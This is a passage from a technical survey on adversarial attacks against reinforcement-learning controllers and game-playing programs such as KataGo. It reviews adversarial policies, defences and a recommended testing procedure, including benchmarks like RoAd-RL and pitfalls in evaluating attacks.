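The runner's readings are correct, because the opponent really is lying there, so this is not strictly an observation perturbation. Gleave and colleagues therefore tested whether the blocker won through what the runner observed or by getting in the way. They replaced the runner's readings of its opponent with fixed values from a typical starting position. The blinded runner did worse than before against a normal blocker but beat the adversarial one in 99 per cent of games, so the adversarial blocker had been winning through what the runner observed.

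Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the result, because blockers that moved at random or lay limp, without being optimised against the runner, won less than 1 per cent of games. The attack was weaker when the adversary had less freedom. In a sumo contest, where falling over means losing, the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring, and it beat only one of three victims more often than normal opponents did. The attack was also less effective against victims with four-legged bodies, which have fewer joints to observe.

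In later work, attackers don't have to take part in the contest. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained bystanders that share the victim's environment. The bystanders don't know the victim's reward, so they learn from visible signs of failure, such as damage and delay. In four scenarios from the strategy game StarCraft II, they cut the victims' win rates by 87 to 96 per cent. In a driving simulator, the reductions were 80 per cent on a highway and 40 per cent at an intersection. It isn't possible to tell from win rates alone whether the bystanders misled the driver or blocked the road. In the earlier work, blinding the runner made that kind of distinction possible.

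Recent game-playing policies still have this weakness. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in the fighting game Street Fighter, a newly trained opponent could still exploit policies trained with several competitive methods. Human players could also beat these policies fairly consistently by defending and timing low kicks.

Training against a known adversary gives only partial protection. Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner, with half of its games against the adversarial blocker, and it learned to beat that blocker. A new adversary then beat the retrained runner by tripping it. Unlike the first blocker's strategy, this one relied on physical contact, which suggests that the retraining had removed at least some of the original weakness.

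The board game Go is a harder test of such defences, because the programs are far stronger than any human and every position they receive is accurate and legal. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack that gets KataGo, a leading program, to build a ring of stones and then fail to detect that the ring is in danger of capture. The attack worked even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, and one of the researchers learned to carry it out by hand.

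*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences for Go programs. Training on examples of the attack cut the existing adversary's win rate to zero, but training that adversary further, using 8 per cent as much computation as the defence, raised it to 92 per cent. Nine alternating rounds of attack and defence produced a program that beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. However, a newly trained adversary, using less than 5 per cent as much training computation as the program, still won 81 per cent of games against it at a moderate search depth. Switching the network's design to a vision transformer didn't remove the weakness either.

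Go has no natural equivalent of a perturbation within radius ε, so Tseng and colleagues defined robustness in other ways. A robust program should not make losing blunders that a human would avoid, training an adversary to beat it should take a great deal of computation, and extra thinking time should help it overcome its weaknesses. The defended Go programs did badly on the second criterion, because training an adversary took a small fraction of the computation used to train them. These criteria also apply to controllers whose attackers have no natural perturbation budget.

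## How should a controller be tested?

No attack can prove that a controller is robust. An attack that fails may just be weak, so the lowest return a tester finds is only an upper limit on the worst-case return. It makes sense to start with the attacks that need the least computation, because one successful attack is enough to reject a policy.

The field has no standard testing procedure. The order below draws mainly on two large evaluations, one by Zhang and colleagues in 2021 and the other by a different team in 2026.

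### Before the first attack

The tester has to specify which readings the attacker can alter, how large the changes can be, how fast they can vary, and whether the attacker has the network's weights, because every later result depends on these choices. Measured sensor error is the best basis for the limit on the changes' size, as with the 3-degree limit in the ANYmal tests.

The attacker should also know about any defence. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that act on camera images through a learned model of their surroundings. It measured how much of the lost return a defence restored against an attacker who ignored the defence and against one who adapted to it. Defences that clean up the image helped little against the adaptive attacker. If the controller has a memory, the adversary needs one too, so Zhang and colleagues (a different team) used LSTM adversaries against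 their LSTM policies.

The tester should next compare the policy's natural return with what a good policy earns on the same task. A poor policy can look robust because it has little return to lose. Counting falls and safety violations also helps, since an attack can cause these without lowering the return much.

### From noise to learned adversaries

| Test | What a pass rules out | What a pass leaves open |
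|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Failure under ordinary sensor noise of that size | Rare harmful combinations of errors, especially with many readings |
| MAD, with restarts | Failure under the largest changes in action that the search found | Smaller changes that do more harm in the long run |
| Robust Sarsa (RS), with several critics | Failures that these critics could find from undisturbed runs | Failures that need a planned series of false readings |
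| Learned adversaries, including PA-AD | Failures that these adversaries learned to cause | Better-trained adversaries, larger budgets and other kinds of sensor fault |

If a controller fails the test in any row, it is not robust at that perturbation budget, provided the attack stayed within its limits. Passing a test only justifies moving on to the next row.

Even the test in the last row has a poor record of establishing that a policy is robust. Li and colleagues describe how newer attacks, including a 2024 attack that links its perturbations over time, kept damaging policies previously considered robust.

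### Hundreds of adversaries for one policy

Zhang and colleagues' 2021 protocol is still a good model. They ranked 21 policies from each training method by their lowest return under noise, a critic-based attack, MAD and RS, and picked the median policy. They then trained 100 to 200 adversaries against it, varying the adversaries' learning rates and amount of random exploration, and reported the lowest average return that any attack achieved. For RS, they used the lowest result from 30 separately trained critics.

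In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) tested policies much more extensively. They applied eight training methods to three robots and ran 2,328 attackers against each of the 24 resulting policies: 1,296 PA-AD attackers, 600 plain learned adversaries and 432 RS attackers. Each attacker played 1,000 episodes. Testing one policy took about 1,382 hours of processor time.

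The strongest attack varied by policy. RS produced the lowest return for 13 of the 24 policies, the plain learned adversary for 8 and PA-AD for 3, although many of the differences were tiny. A tester who ran only PA-AD, often the strongest attack in earlier studies, would have missed the lowest return for 21 policies.

Andam and colleagues report the best policy for each method, whereas the 2021 protocol reports the median. The best policy shows what a method can achieve after a search, and the median shows what a typical training run produces. Neither figure describes the particular network that someone is about to deploy, so that network should be tested directly.

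### Settings that change the verdict

**Gradient steps and restarts.** In the tanh example, a MAD search misses the larger of the two peaks half the time with one random start and about 3 per cent of the time with five. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) gives a check that a tester can use to choose the number of steps. The tester records the best value found so far at each step. If the last ten steps contributed at least 1 per cent of the total improvement, the search needs more steps or larger ones.

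If the controller's return is still falling when the adversary's training ends, the tester should train the adversary for longer. If the return has stopped falling, a stronger attack may still exist, because the adversary may be stuck. The 2021 protocol varied the settings for this reason.

**A controller should be tested with several budgets.** The clipped controllers described earlier, with gains of 0.3, 0.7 and 1, survive sensor errors of up to 1.67, 3.57 and 4 respectively. All three pass a test with a budget of 1 and fail one with a budget of 4.5. With a budget of 3, only the controller with a gain of 0.3 fails. Distinguishing the other two requires a budget between 3.57 and 4.

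**Tests should cover several training runs.** Smoothness training produced Walker2d policies with worst returns of 2,908 in 2021, 997 in 2025 and 401 in 2026, though the attacks and training settings also differed. Results can also change within a single run. One of Zhang and colleagues' Hopper policies scored 3,181 under the RS attack when training was 80 per cent complete, but 2,244 at the end.

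The smoothed Hopper policy from 2021 had nearly the same average return under RS and the learned adversary. The standard deviation, however, was 42 under RS and 791 under the learned adversary, which probably caused some much worse episodes. Andam and colleagues report the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the episodes, so a robot that falls in one episode out of five can score as well as one that never falls.

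Choosing the lowest of many averages also introduces a bias. Suppose 150 adversaries are equally strong and returns have a standard deviation of 700. An average over 50 episodes is typically off by about 100 points, and the lowest of the 150 averages will be about 260 points too low. Rerunning the selected adversary on new episodes removes this bias.

### Signs of a failed attack

An attack can fail for technical reasons unrelated to the policy. The table combines checks for classifiers, taken from Pintor and colleagues and *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, with others suited to controllers.

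| Sign | Possible cause | What to run next |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise does more damage than a gradient attack | Misleading gradients or the wrong objective | A search without gradients for the same objective, then a learned adversary |
| The results match those without an attack exactly | The attack changed nothing | A search from a random starting point, with a log of the changes in readings and actions |
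| One gradient step beats many | A bad step size, or code that returns the last point instead of the best | The same attack with other step sizes, more restarts and the best point saved |
| A larger budget does less harm | The search gets stuck | A search that starts from the best perturbations for the smaller budget |
| RS beats a learned adversary | Too little training or poor settings | Longer training with more settings |
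| The attack fails even with the full input range | Flat regions or an unsuitable objective | A different objective |

Several of these signs appear in the 2021 results, which cover 28 policies. Random noise lowered the return more than the critic-based attack did for 14 of them. For two policies, the average and spread of the return are exactly the same under the critic-based attack as without an attack, so either the attack had no effect or the results contain a copying error. RS lowered the return more than the learned adversary did for five policies, even though each policy had faced at least 100 adversaries.

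An attack that returns the last point of its search can find a damaging input, move past it and report failure. This fault is easy to overlook. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python attack libraries.

Some of these checks need adjusting for controllers. One of Pintor and colleagues' warning signs is a zero gradient at the original input, but MAD always has a zero gradient there, so the tester should check at a random point nearby. Comparing returns can also mislead, because MAD is not designed to minimize the return. For 19 of the 28 policies, MAD perturbations computed on an imitator lowered the return more than those computed on the real network. That pattern would suggest gradient masking in a classifier, but for a controller the tester should first compare how far each attack moved the actions.

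The policy may still be vulnerable even if none of the signs appears. Pintor and colleagues compare their checks to software testing, which finds known kinds of bugs but cannot show that a program has no bugs.

### The RoAd-RL benchmark

RoAd-RL, a free library that Mohan and colleagues published in June 2026, makes such tests easier to repeat. The user chooses a policy, an attack, a defence and a measure of performance, and can replace any one without rewriting the rest.

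The accompanying benchmark covers two simulated tasks, landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) and driving on a highway, each with policies trained by DQN, PPO and SAC. The attacks are FGSM, 10-step PGD and JSMA, which changes only the two most influential readings at each step. The defences alter the observation before it reaches the policy, for example by averaging the last three observations or replacing suspicious ones. Mohan and colleagues tested 192 combinations with budgets from 0 to 0.05, for a total of 115,200 episodes.

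Their main score is the area under the curve of return against budget, divided by the same area without an attack or defence. A score of 1 means no loss of return.

| Task and policy | Attack | No defence | Averaging | Attack detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, DQN | FGSM | 0.793 | 0.805 | −2.018 |
| LunarLander, DQN | PGD | 0.848 | 0.871 | −2.019 |
| LunarLander, SAC | PGD | 0.590 | 0.752 | −0.634 |
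| Highway, DQN | PGD | 0.989 | 0.993 | 0.979 |
| Highway, SAC | PGD | 1.004 | 0.530 | 0.170 |

Some defences did far more harm than the attacks. The detector ruined the landing policies, so a tester should measure every defence both with and without an attack. Averaging nearly halved the highway score of the SAC policy, which the attacks had not harmed, although Mohan and colleagues call averaging consistently strong. The attacks are also not adapted to the defence. An attacker who holds the same error for three steps gets it through the averaging at full strength.

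The benchmark is better at comparing defences under simple attacks than at showing that a policy is safe. It has no learned adversary. FGSM also beats PGD on the DQN landing policy, which is one of the warning signs above. The PPO landing policy scores up to 1.47 under attack, but Mohan and colleagues say it was barely better than random to begin with. The PPO highway policy scores exactly 1.000 with every attack and defence. Mohan and colleagues count this as robustness, but a policy that ignored its readings would get the same result.

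A single score for all budgets can also hide a sudden drop in return. A policy that keeps its full return up to a budget of 0.025 and loses all of it at 0.05 would score 0.75, so the full curve of return against budget is more useful.

### Budgets that no controller could survive

A test can't show which controller is better if the attacker's budget is so large that every possible controller fails. The clipped system, for example, cannot recover once x is more than 5 in either direction. An attacker with a budget of 5 can report x = 0 for as long as the system is recoverable. The controller then gets no information about x and has to send the same commands wherever the system starts. If two runs start slightly apart, the gap between them grows by 20 per cent at each step, so at least one of them eventually becomes unrecoverable.

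*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* makes a related argument about training, using the example of an agent that has to cross a narrow bridge. In open country, an attacker can hide nearly everything from the agent and it can still recover. The same attack on the bridge makes crossing almost impossible, even with unlimited training, so the agent has no successes to learn from.

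The proposed remedy limits the attacker by the return that remains achievable. For each state and action, the best policy adapted to the attack must still be able to reach a value of at least

Q_worst + α (Q_natural − Q_worst)

where Q_natural is the best achievable value without an attack, Q_worst is the best achievable value under the worst attack, and α is between 0 and 1. If these values are 100 and 20 and α is 0.6, a value of at least 68 must remain within reach. The attacker can therefore use large perturbations in open country but only small ones on the bridge.

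Nobody can compute the best adapted policy for a robot, so the practical version uses a slightly older copy of the policy in training. A critic estimates the return for 40 perturbation sizes, and the program draws the attack from a range set by the largest acceptable size. On HalfCheetah, policies trained at one fixed perturbation size were robust mainly near that size, so testing them only there would have overstated their robustness. Training with α = 0.6 gave higher returns across the range, with three training runs per setting.

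This method needs a change before it can serve as a test. If the tested policy is its own reference, the attack adjusts to leave that policy a set share of its return, so weak and strong policies can get similar results. The tester must instead compare the perturbation sizes or use the same independent reference for every policy. An impossible budget can still be worth reporting if it matches the real sensor's errors, because it shows that the robot needs a better sensor or a stronger motor.
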